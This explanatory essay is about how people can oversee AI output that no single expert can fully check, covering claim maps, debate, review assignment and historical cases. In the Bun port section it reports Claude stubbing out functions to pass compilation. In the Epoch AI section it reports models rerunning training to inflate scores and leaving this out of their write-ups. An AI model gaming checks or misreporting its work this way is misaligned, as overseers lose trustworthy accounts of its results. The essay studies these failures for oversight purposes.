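# Overseeing AI output that no single human expert can fully check

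## Why some AI output has no single competent checker

Experts usually check each other's work. A journal editor sends a mathematical proof to a referee who knows the field, and a software team asks a second programmer to read a change before it goes into the product. Both practices rely on at least one person who can follow all of the work and has time to do so. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now produce proofs, programs and research results for which no such person exists.

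A single expert may be unable to check an AI output for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The output may draw on several specialties, so that each expert can judge only part of it. It may be within one person's competence but too long for them to read. Or it may fall within a single field but exceed what even the best expert in that field can judge. Actual cases tend to mix these reasons, though one usually dominates.

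### Three cases from 2026

Lattice cryptography is a field where checking AI output can take several specialties. It hides secrets in high-dimensional grids called lattices, and two US standards that should withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shared AI-found results about these lattices with several outside cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) followed two weeks later. The group has 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

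The main result was a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices in roughly n raised to a multiple of log n steps, where n is the size of each structured component. For large n, that is far fewer steps than cryptographers had expected. The algebra alone cannot show whether the attack endangers the standards, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, whereas the attack gets its advantage only as n grows. A reviewer therefore has to understand both the algorithm and the design of the standards. Somebody must then estimate how many operations the attack would need on a quantum computer (far more than 2^1000, even against the smallest versions), and somebody must advise the engineers who are replacing older systems now. The group does not claim that a single cryptographer could not have covered all this, and a few perhaps could, but number theory,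 quantum algorithms, estimating computing resources and standards work are separate specialties. The group also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it needs, so part of the check came from the same kind of source as the work under review.

The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was hard to check mainly because of its length. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated it in 11 days in May 2026 under one supervising engineer, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. The change that went into the product added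 1,009,272 lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour working days, to read them.

Sumner did not attempt it. Bun already had a test suite in a third language, TypeScript, with about a million automatic comparisons between what the program does and what it should do, and the port had to pass all of it on six platforms. At least two other copies of Claude were shown only the new code for each change and told to find faults in it. Sumner also read much of the new code beside the old and checked that the tests were actually running. These checks caught many errors but missed some. By July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port but no longer did, and had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One such line both performed an action and checked its result. Rust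 removes that type of check from the finished program, so the action was removed too, although it still worked in the developers' debugging version. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release of the port on 20 August. A port is easier to check by reading samples than a program written from scratch, because the old program shows what each new line should do.

A result in topology comes closest to exceeding the best expert. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held, roughly, that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere is also a sphere in the stricter, smooth sense. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The six papers, dated 4 December, come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can test every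 step. That program accepted the central theorem, according to the build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers run to about 465 pages and approach the problem from two sides, knot theory and gauge theory, according to 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

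Kim Morrison co-invented the "lasagna modules" on which the knot-theory route rests, and so is about as well placed as anyone to judge it. Yet Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, offered no verdict from reading the argument. The Lean proof follows the gauge-theory route, and since nobody has yet produced one for the lasagna argument, Morrison wrote, "maybe it is nonsense". The remark was half a joke, made one day after the release, too soon for anybody to have worked through 465 pages, so it does not establish that the argument is beyond Morrison. Even so, it is striking that Morrison turned straight to a machine check and invited other people's AI systems to help write it.

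More readers would solve Bun's problem, at extra expense, and the right mix of readers would solve the cryptographers' problem. Neither helps when even the best available reader cannot follow the argument. People then have to rely on other evidence, such as a mechanical proof check or a second derivation by a different route.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods people use to supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Samuel Bowman and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", which fits the exotic spheres. An older definition, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, fits Bun better because it emphasizes making good use of limited human oversight.

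Debate is one of the three main types of method in this research. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and each tries to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to attack, so that a judge who could never have found the answer can still pick the right side.

Task decomposition splits a question that nobody can judge as a whole into smaller questions that a person can judge, then combines those judgements into an overall verdict. The aim is to keep each judgement small enough for a person to make, however large the whole question becomes.

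With AI feedback, a second model criticises or grades the first model's output, and people read the criticisms or set the grading rules. This is meant to make better use of limited human attention, since people can often confirm a flaw they would not have found themselves.

It is unclear how far these methods have spread beyond the laboratory. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield see progress in limited scenarios but find no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. They also say they know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. That claim rests on what the three had come across, which is weaker evidence than a systematic search, and their paper proposes its own remedy (oral examinations of the people responsible for AI-written work). The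 claim is still plausible, because debate, decomposition and AI feedback mostly extend what a single judge can check, and leave open how a hundred judges should divide a job and combine their findings.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. The exotic spheres appeared about two months later, so the gap may be shorter than they expect.

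### What a team can know

Large teams of scientists faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and some would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Each author had good reasons to believe the result, but these were mostly reasons to believe that some colleague had good reasons.

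Hardwig argued that if a person who knows something must have the evidence for it, as the traditional view holds, then none of the 99 authors knows what the paper reports, and the same is true of much of modern science. He thought that conclusion absurd and saw two ways to avoid it. One is to say that the group knows, because the team as a whole has all the evidence even though no member does. This preserves the link between knowledge and evidence, but the knower is no longer a person. The other is to say that individuals can know "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. This keeps persons as the knowers but gives up the link to evidence. Hardwig suggested that the first option might be easier to accept.

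Either way, the members depend on trust. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig wrote that a scientist has to trust a colleague to be truthful, competent, conscientious, and realistic about the limits of that competence. Peer review and replication reduce the need for this trust but cannot remove it, because they are done by other people who must also be trusted.

*Epistemic Tit for Tat* (Michel Blais, 1987) objected to the earlier paper, arguing that scientists need not rely on one another's good character. They deal with each other repeatedly, and a cheat who is found out loses the others' cooperation, so everyone has a selfish reason to be honest. This plausibly explains why the trust is reasonable, but scientists still depend on one another, because even a colleague with excellent incentives holds evidence that the others have not seen.

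The organiser of a check can say that the group knows the result only if its members between them hold all the evidence, including the evidence that the parts fit together. If ninety-nine people have each verified a part but nobody has checked how the parts fit together, the group does not know the result.

### How a large physics experiment divides the work

Physics teams have grown about thirtyfold since Hardwig's example. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, each have more than 3,000 members (Wells 2022, *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*). ATLAS's roughly 170 institutes each have one vote on a board that makes policy and elects a spokesperson for three years (Hoffmann 2012, *The Role of Open and Global Communication in Particle Physics*).

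Four kinds of group do the technical work. Detector groups build and run the detector's layers. One layer records the paths of charged particles, others measure the energy of electrons and photons or of heavier particles such as protons, and the outermost detects muons, which are like electrons but heavier and pass through the inner layers. Calibration groups work out how to convert a raw electronic signal into an energy or a position, and how uncertain that figure is. In ATLAS, the detector groups do some of this themselves and "combined performance" groups do the rest. Software groups write the programs that select which collisions to keep and those that later link scattered signals into particle tracks. Analysis groups use the resulting data, which all members share, to search for a particular particle or measure a particular process.

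All of them contribute to a published number, and the people at the end of the process cannot retrace every step. Protons collide about a billion times a second at the centre of ATLAS, and the experiment can record at most about 1,000 of those events (Junk and Lyons, 2021, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). The rest are lost, so an analyst looking for the Higgs boson cannot check whether the selection program threw away the wrong collisions, and has to rely on colleagues' studies of how often that happens. Collaborators coordinate much of this work by talking. Hoffmann counts around 40,000 ATLAS meetings between 2006 and 2010, of which 4,600 dealt with computing, 5,600 with physics and 3,000 with the inner detector alone. Hoffmann thinks this is an excellent way to avoid errors, though the figures measure effort rather than errors caught.

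Besides the meetings, the collaborations use three kinds of formal check. Before publication, committees of members who did not carry out an analysis question it; at CMS a paper goes through several such stages. Blinding hides the result from the analysts until they have fixed their methods, so that wanting a particular answer cannot influence their choices. A cross-check requires another subgroup or another method to produce the same number. Hoffmann calls the existence of two rival experiments with very different designs, ATLAS and CMS, the "ultimate quality control". Junk and Lyons, both particle physicists, judge the quality of the field's results to be generally quite high, but they also describe one result that turned out to be false even though other groups had replicated it.

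### What changes when the author is an AI system

These checks developed around human authors. In a physics collaboration, a colleague who doubts any number can ask the person who produced it. When an AI system writes the whole output, there is no such person to ask. Sumner spent about three hours settling translation rules with Claude and monitored the work for most of the 11 days, but no person wrote the Rust code. People can question the model, but its answer may not match the process that generated the output. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure as post-hoc rationalisation. The two accounts of trust are also hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what a conscientious character would amount to in one, and a copy that stops running when its task ends has no future cooperation to lose.

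Supervisors' understanding may also weaken. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Speed also makes AI output hard to check. ATLAS took about two decades to go from first ideas to first results, which left time for its many meetings. Bun's port took 11 days, and the flow of changes did not slow afterwards. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision) from the project's automated account on 9 July, and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later found more than 5,000 open in the project as a whole. In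 the preceding month the automated account had made 15,800 commits, or saved changes, against Sumner's 790. Both writers are critics of the rewrite, and a long queue is weak evidence about the quality of the changes in it, since a program can open any number of requests that nobody needs. But the automated account's queue nearly doubled in 18 days, so requests were arriving faster than anyone was clearing them. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and human review comments per line fell.

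The check itself may also shape an AI system's output. Developers train models partly by rewarding output that passes tests, and a model can learn to pass a test without doing the job. Bodkin and colleagues mention incomplete implementations and faked tests among the known forms of this. The Bun port produced a mild example. At one stage Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, which means passing Rust's automatic checks. Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, and began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within a few hours.

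Human analysts also bias their results, which is why physicists use blind analysis, but they have not been trained over thousands of rounds against the committee that will judge them. Sumner was reading the output as it came, and the test suite that followed compilation would probably have exposed the stand-ins anyway. If compiling had been the last check, an empty function would have counted as finished work.

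## Splitting the output into claims that one specialist can judge

The empty stand-ins in the Bun port compiled, but they didn't do what the old functions did, and a working program has to meet both requirements. Before several people can divide a check, someone has to write such requirements down, because nobody can take responsibility for an unlisted claim. A *claim map* lists the critical claims in the output, with arrows showing which claims depend on which. A claim is critical if its falsity would leave the overall conclusion unsupported.

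### Building the map

Suppose an AI system has written a plan for a new malaria drug. The organiser of the check first states the plan's conclusion as a claim that could prove false: "A three-day course of this drug will cure children safely, at a price that health ministries in the affected countries can pay." The organiser then asks what must be true for that claim to hold. The molecule must kill the parasite, the dose must be safe for a small child, the planned trial must be large enough to show both, a factory must be able to make enough tablets, and the price must cover the cost. The organiser then asks what must be true for each of these claims to hold.

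For the dose to be safe, for instance, the tablets must contain no harmful impurity. Neither a chemist nor a toxicologist can judge this claim alone, so the organiser splits it in two. A chemist can judge whether the production process leaves less than 0.1% of a certain by-product in the tablet, and a toxicologist can judge whether that amount would harm a ten-kilogram child. The organiser stops splitting there, because each claim now has a specialist who can settle it alone from evidence they understand.

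The original claim also depends on a third, that no other by-product matters. To judge it, a person has to know both which by-products the process could form and which of them would be dangerous. The organiser can try to split this claim too, but will probably be left with another of the same kind. A critical claim that nobody can judge without knowledge from two or more specialties is a *boundary claim*. The organiser marks it on the map, and it needs an owner as much as the other claims do. These leftover claims are easy to forget, so at every split it helps to add the claim that the parts together establish the whole.

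Much of what an AI system writes does not belong on the map. If the plan cites two toxicity studies and either would be enough, the critical claim is that at least one of them is sound. When a claim fails, the arrows show which claims above it have lost their support and which are unaffected.

Suppose the finished map for the malaria plan has 120 critical claims in five specialties: chemistry, toxicology, trial statistics, manufacturing and health economics. Ninety fall inside one specialty and 30 are boundary claims. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so six are false on average, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. After one check, a given claim has a 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, chance of containing an undetected error. If errors occur independently and the team corrects every one it finds, the chance that no errors remain is 0.99^120, or about 30%.

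So a team that has checked every claim, with fairly good reviewers, would still more likely than not sign a plan with a false critical claim in it. To reach a 95% chance of a clean plan with one check per claim, reviewers would have to find more than 99% of the errors. Splitting the claims further does not help by itself. With 240 claims half the size, each half as likely to be false, the chance of a clean plan is still about 30%. Splitting improves the odds only if it raises the detection rate, which happens when a specialist with a narrow question finds errors that a generalist with a broad one would miss.

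The 5% and the 80% are illustrative assumptions. Giving reviewers the same 80% on boundary claims is generous, because those claims are harder to judge.

### Drawing the map from data, code and logs

The summary or paper that an AI system usually delivers with its work may leave out the claim that most needs checking. Copying the claims from that document is the quickest way to draw a claim map, but the map would then have the same gap.

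The research group Epoch AI ran into this when it tested whether AI systems can invent new training methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to find a better technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. The group compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable's technique brought no improvement.

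Both models reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look better by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

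They also point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue, which makes a map copied from them more dangerous. A reviewer given the claim "the new method scores higher than the old one" could have looked up the numbers and approved it. The false claim, that the gain did not come from picking the luckiest of several runs, appeared nowhere in Sol's text, so nobody copying claims from that text would have put it on the map. With a plain list of the training runs, it is obvious to ask whether the gain came from picking the luckiest one. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored best on the task by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had evidently memorised in training. It did not mention this either, but the record shows it searching the code for the technique's abbreviation.

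But complete and honest records can still contain unsound reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use each. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the team read the code and the raw model output and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better story. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

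One agent had to design a detector that warns when the data fed to a prediction model have changed in character. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal exists. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". On a claim map, the conclusion would rest on six claims of the form "this signal does not work", which may all be true, and on a seventh, that the six signals cover everything worth trying. Only the seventh is plainly unsupported. An organiser adds this sort of claim by asking at each split whether the parts are enough to support the conclusion.

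An AI reviewer that could read only the finished paper, not the logs, made nearly the same objection. A careful reader can find faulty reasoning from the document alone, but needs the records to find what the document omits. The AI reviewer also listed its objection among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. The agent added caveats and narrowed its claims until the paper was honest but of little interest. A map that marks the critical claims would at least have shown which objection was fatal.

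Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The AI reviewers agreed with the human graders, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the particular faults they found. That agreement is weaker support for the verdicts, because the agents' internal reviewer never accepted a draft and might have rejected good papers too. Developers have since released stronger models.

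The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two of the researchers. An organiser with less time can start with the list of runs, the changes to the data, and the code that produced the headline number, which the computer records regardless of what the model writes about itself. For the malaria plan, these records would include every molecule the AI system considered and every simulation it ran on the chosen one, including those that the plan does not mention.

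### Six referees for one proof

The best-known case of mathematicians dividing up the checking of a proof began in June 1993, when Andrew Wiles of Princeton announced that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He had worked on the proof for seven years, mostly in secret, so few colleagues had tested the argument while he was developing it.

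The top of the claim map already existed. The PBS documentary *The Proof* (1997) sets out the argument. Any solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to a strange elliptic curve (the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation). That curve would not be "modular", meaning it would have no counterpart among a family of extremely symmetric functions. But all elliptic curves are modular, so there can be no solution. Ken Ribet had proved the second of these claims in the 1980s, and Wiles set out to prove the third. *Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (1993) explains that he proved only part of the third claim, but enough to prove Fermat's theorem. The referees could therefore concentrate on that branch of the map.

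According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the editor of *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided Wiles' 200-page manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, also at Princeton, spent two months checking every logical step of his section with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. When they could not follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. In late August, one of his answers did not satisfy them. Wiles looked again and found a gap in the argument. It seemed easy to repair at first but grew as he worked on it.

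Wiles found a solution only in September 1994, with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The mathematician Gerd Faltings (1995) writes in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the new paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". In terms of a claim map, Wiles and Taylor replaced a failed claim with a new branch, which somebody then had to check.

The division seems to have worked for three reasons. Katz's section was small enough for two people to examine line by line. He treated his own failure to follow a step as a finding, and kept asking until he had an answer he could check. He also worked from the manuscript, whereas the 1993 report on the proof relied largely on notes from Wiles's lectures. That report was finished more than two months after Katz's decisive question, but it stated only that referees were still checking the proof. A lecture,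 like an AI system's summary, leaves out the detail needed to see this gap.

One success does not show how reliable the method is. Nautilus does not describe how the other five referees worked, and the fault happened to lie inside one section. If two sections had each been correct but used the same term in different senses, a referee who read only one of them could have missed the mismatch. Wiles was also a single author working in one broad field, so his referees shared far more knowledge than a toxicologist and a health economist do.

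Katz's questions are the part an organiser can copy most directly for AI output. But while Wiles's early fixes took effort, a language model can produce a plausible fix in seconds, as often as anyone asks. The organiser should therefore add each fix to the map as a new claim for somebody to check, and have any claim that has needed several fixes checked more closely.

### Whether hard tasks come apart

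A mathematical proof already consists of steps, so less structured tasks are a harder test of task decomposition. The research organisation Ought studied decomposition under the name *factored cognition*. In an experiment published in 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step of an argument, without the review. Together, the participants could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

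Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had somewhat more success with books in 2021. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People who had not read the book could judge each step, because they only had to compare a summary with the text it was based on. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as ones that people wrote, but many read like a list of events. Splitting the book may have caused this, since the importance of an early event may become clear only later in the book.

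Those models were far weaker than today's, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. Each agent gave parts of the work to subagents, which were further copies of the model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that a log review found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check, and it caught all five before the final draft. The engineering also divided well into parts, and the agents repaired faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. They did much worse at judging whether the project as a whole was still worth pursuing. Either agent could have started a subagent with no memory of the failing approach, but neither did this to rethink the project.

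### Arguments with no findable error

Even when an argument is split perfectly into claims, it can be wrong without anyone being able to show which claim is false. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and an AI system argues that x is itself prime. The system divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, a reviewer would have to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

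A quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors. So everyone can be confident that the argument contains an error, yet each reviewer, asked about one interval, would truthfully report finding nothing wrong. Something similar could happen with the malaria plan. Suppose the AI system argues that the drug is safe in every group of patients, and lists hundreds of groups by age, other illnesses and other medicines. If the drug causes a few extra deaths overall, the increase may be detectable across all patients but not in any single group, because each group is too small.

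An organiser should therefore record "I found no error" separately from "I have established that this is true". It also helps to look for a check on the whole conclusion that does not depend on checking the parts separately, though one does not always exist. The Miller-Rabin test is such a check for x, and the total number of deaths is one for the drug.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose on its own in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. When debate relies on splitting, one AI system breaks its answer into subclaims and its opponent picks one to attack. A dishonest debater can then win by placing the error where the opponent cannot find it.

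*Prover-estimator debate* changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, still splits the question into subclaims, but the other, the estimator, only states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They split the chosen subclaim and repeat the process until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge. At each level, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's figures will turn out to be too high or too low, and the reward increases with the size of the error.

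Suppose there are ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but also states that one of the ten must be false, so the conclusion fails. The prover has to pick a subclaim on which the estimator is badly wrong. It will most likely pick a true one, and there the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the estimator spreads its doubt the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gets almost no reward, and the estimator has defeated the argument without finding the false subclaim.

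Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this procedure, for any strategy of a dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low while using not much more computation than the prover does. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim it raises and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

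The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

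The guarantee is about averages, so the procedure rewards correct answers over many questions but can still give a wrong answer to a given one. It also assumes that the human's judgement at the last step is correct. In the proven bound, the estimator's computation grows so fast with the number of subclaims per step that ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and nobody can run its construction because it needs the true answers. Experiments with language models would have to test whether training produces such an estimator, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave those to future work.

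Stability is the most important condition for a claim map. Every critical claim in the malaria plan has to hold. If there are q such claims and each has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as q × ε, so ρ is as large as q. The procedure saves effort over attacking subclaims at random only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it saves none for a plan like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the systems supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and keeping the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An organiser can also ask the AI system for a sturdier argument before anyone starts checking. If the claim that the drug spares the liver rests on five separate studies, any three of which would be enough, the plan can survive an undetected error in one of them.

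## Assigning reviewers so that no claim falls between specialties

Once the claim map is finished, the organiser still has to decide who will check each claim. If the organiser sent the whole malaria plan to a chemist, a toxicologist, a statistician, a manufacturing engineer and a health economist and asked for comments, each would probably read the parts that looked like their own field and assume someone else was checking the rest. Some claims would get three readers and others none, and the organiser could not tell which.

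### The coverage table

A table with a row for every critical claim and a column for every specialty prevents this. The organiser marks each specialty that a reviewer would need in order to judge the claim, then writes an owner at the end of the row. A claim with one mark goes to one specialist. A boundary claim has two or more marks, and one reviewer from each marked specialty works on it. A few rows for the malaria plan might look like this:

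| Critical claim | Chemistry | Toxicology | Statistics | Manufacturing | Economics | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process leaves less than 0.1% of the known by-product in the tablet | x | | | | | Chemist |
| That amount is harmless to a ten-kilogram child | | x | | | | Toxicologist |
| No other by-product matters | x | x | | | | Toxicologist, with the chemist |
| The trial is large enough to reveal the side effects that matter | | x | x | | | Statistician, with the toxicologist |
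| The price covers the cost of making the tablets | | | | x | x | Economist, with the engineer |

A working table needs names instead of job titles in the last column, because three toxicologists can each assume another is reviewing the claim.

The two reviewers of a boundary claim have to check it together, with both sets of evidence in front of them. If they passed it from one to the other, the chemist would list the by-products that form in noticeable amounts and the toxicologist would assess only that list. Neither would ask about a by-product that the chemist had left off as negligible but that is poisonous even in traces. One of the two, the owner, has to make sure that the pair reaches and records a verdict, but the owner's opinion counts for no more than the other reviewer's.

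A specialist working alone can sometimes reject a boundary claim but cannot accept one. A toxicologist who knows that the process forms one dangerous by-product can reject the third claim in the table without the chemist's agreement. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgements that an option is wrong to train an AI model, and to estimate how well it performs, on questions that no expert can answer. For instance, a cardiologist may be able to rule out the one heart condition in a list of possible diagnoses without knowing which of the others is right.

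In an idealised case, each question has five options and the expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will pick the ruled-out option a quarter of the time, so a model that picks that option on 5% of the questions is wrong on about 20%. This method can be used to grade a model over thousands of questions, but not to approve a single drug plan, because someone has to accept the plan's claims that fall between specialties.

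The organiser should also check the table for gaps. A row with no marks is a claim that nobody on the team can judge, so the organiser has to recruit someone or record the claim as unchecked. If two specialties share no rows, they may have nothing to settle between them, as could be true of the chemist and the economist, or whoever made the table may have known too little about both fields to see a connection. Asking the two specialists whether they see one takes a few minutes.

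### Matching assumptions to guarantees

A coverage table includes only the claims that somebody has thought of. To find others, the organiser can ask the reviewers of each part to list what it assumes about the other parts and what it guarantees to them. If an assumption has no matching guarantee, the organiser has found a gap and adds it to the table as a new row. Engineers who verify software call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

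In the malaria plan, the toxicologist's list of assumptions might include "a child swallows at most 0.2 milligrams of the known by-product per day". The chemist's list of guarantees includes "the by-product makes up less than 0.1% of the tablet", and the dosing instructions prescribe one 200-milligram tablet a day. Since 0.1% of 200 milligrams is 0.2 milligrams, the chemist's guarantee and the prescribed dose together support the toxicologist's assumption. The two specialists still have to confirm that they interpret the figures the same way. If the chemist's 0.1% were a share of a larger quantity, such as the whole packet, the figures would still appear to match, but the child could get too much.

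The toxicologist also assumes that the tablet still meets this limit when the child swallows it, perhaps after two years in a hot storeroom. The chemist guarantees the tablet's purity on the day it leaves the production line, and the engineer guarantees that the packet keeps out moisture, but nobody guarantees that heat won't turn some of the drug into more of the by-product. All three specialists have written true statements, so a reviewer can find this gap only by comparing their lists. Closing it requires a high-temperature storage test or a shorter expiry date, and someone responsible for the new claim.

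A guarantee that matches no assumption is also worth asking about, because it may be unnecessary or another reviewer may be relying on it without realizing.

Even when an AI system wrote all the parts, the reviewers should list at least the assumptions themselves. The system's own lists will probably match, but if it overlooked ageing when it wrote the toxicology, it may well overlook ageing again when it lists what the toxicology assumes. Once the reviewers have written their lists, they should use the system's version to look for items they forgot.

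### What unowned boundaries cost

Suppose perfect reviewers find and correct every error in the malaria plan's 90 single-specialty claims, but nobody is assigned the 30 boundary claims. If each claim again has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that the plan is free of errors is 0.95^30, or about 21%. That is lower than the 30% chance when ordinary reviewers check all 120 claims.

Boundary reviewers do not have to be very good to improve on the 21% chance of a clean plan. If the other 90 claims are still error-free, reviewers who find half of the boundary errors raise that chance to about 47%, and reviewers who find 80% raise it to about 74%.

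The number of boundaries also grows faster than the number of specialties. Among k specialties there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so five specialties have 10 pairs and twelve have 66. The malaria plan has an average of three boundary claims per pair. At that rate, a plan with twelve specialties would have 198 of them, and if nobody owned any, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 26,000. The chance should be better in real plans because many pairs of specialties share no claims, but the formula also leaves out claims that need three specialties at once. An organiser who finds one reviewer competent in two neighbouring fields removes a boundary, which may help more than adding a second expert in either field.

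### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a problem at the boundary between two teams. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver operated the spacecraft, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it.

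The orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path. The interface specification required the figures in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software supplied them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. They were aiming to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. By an hour before arrival, their estimate had fallen to 110 kilometres. The actual figure was about 57, well below the minimum of 80 that the orbiter could survive.

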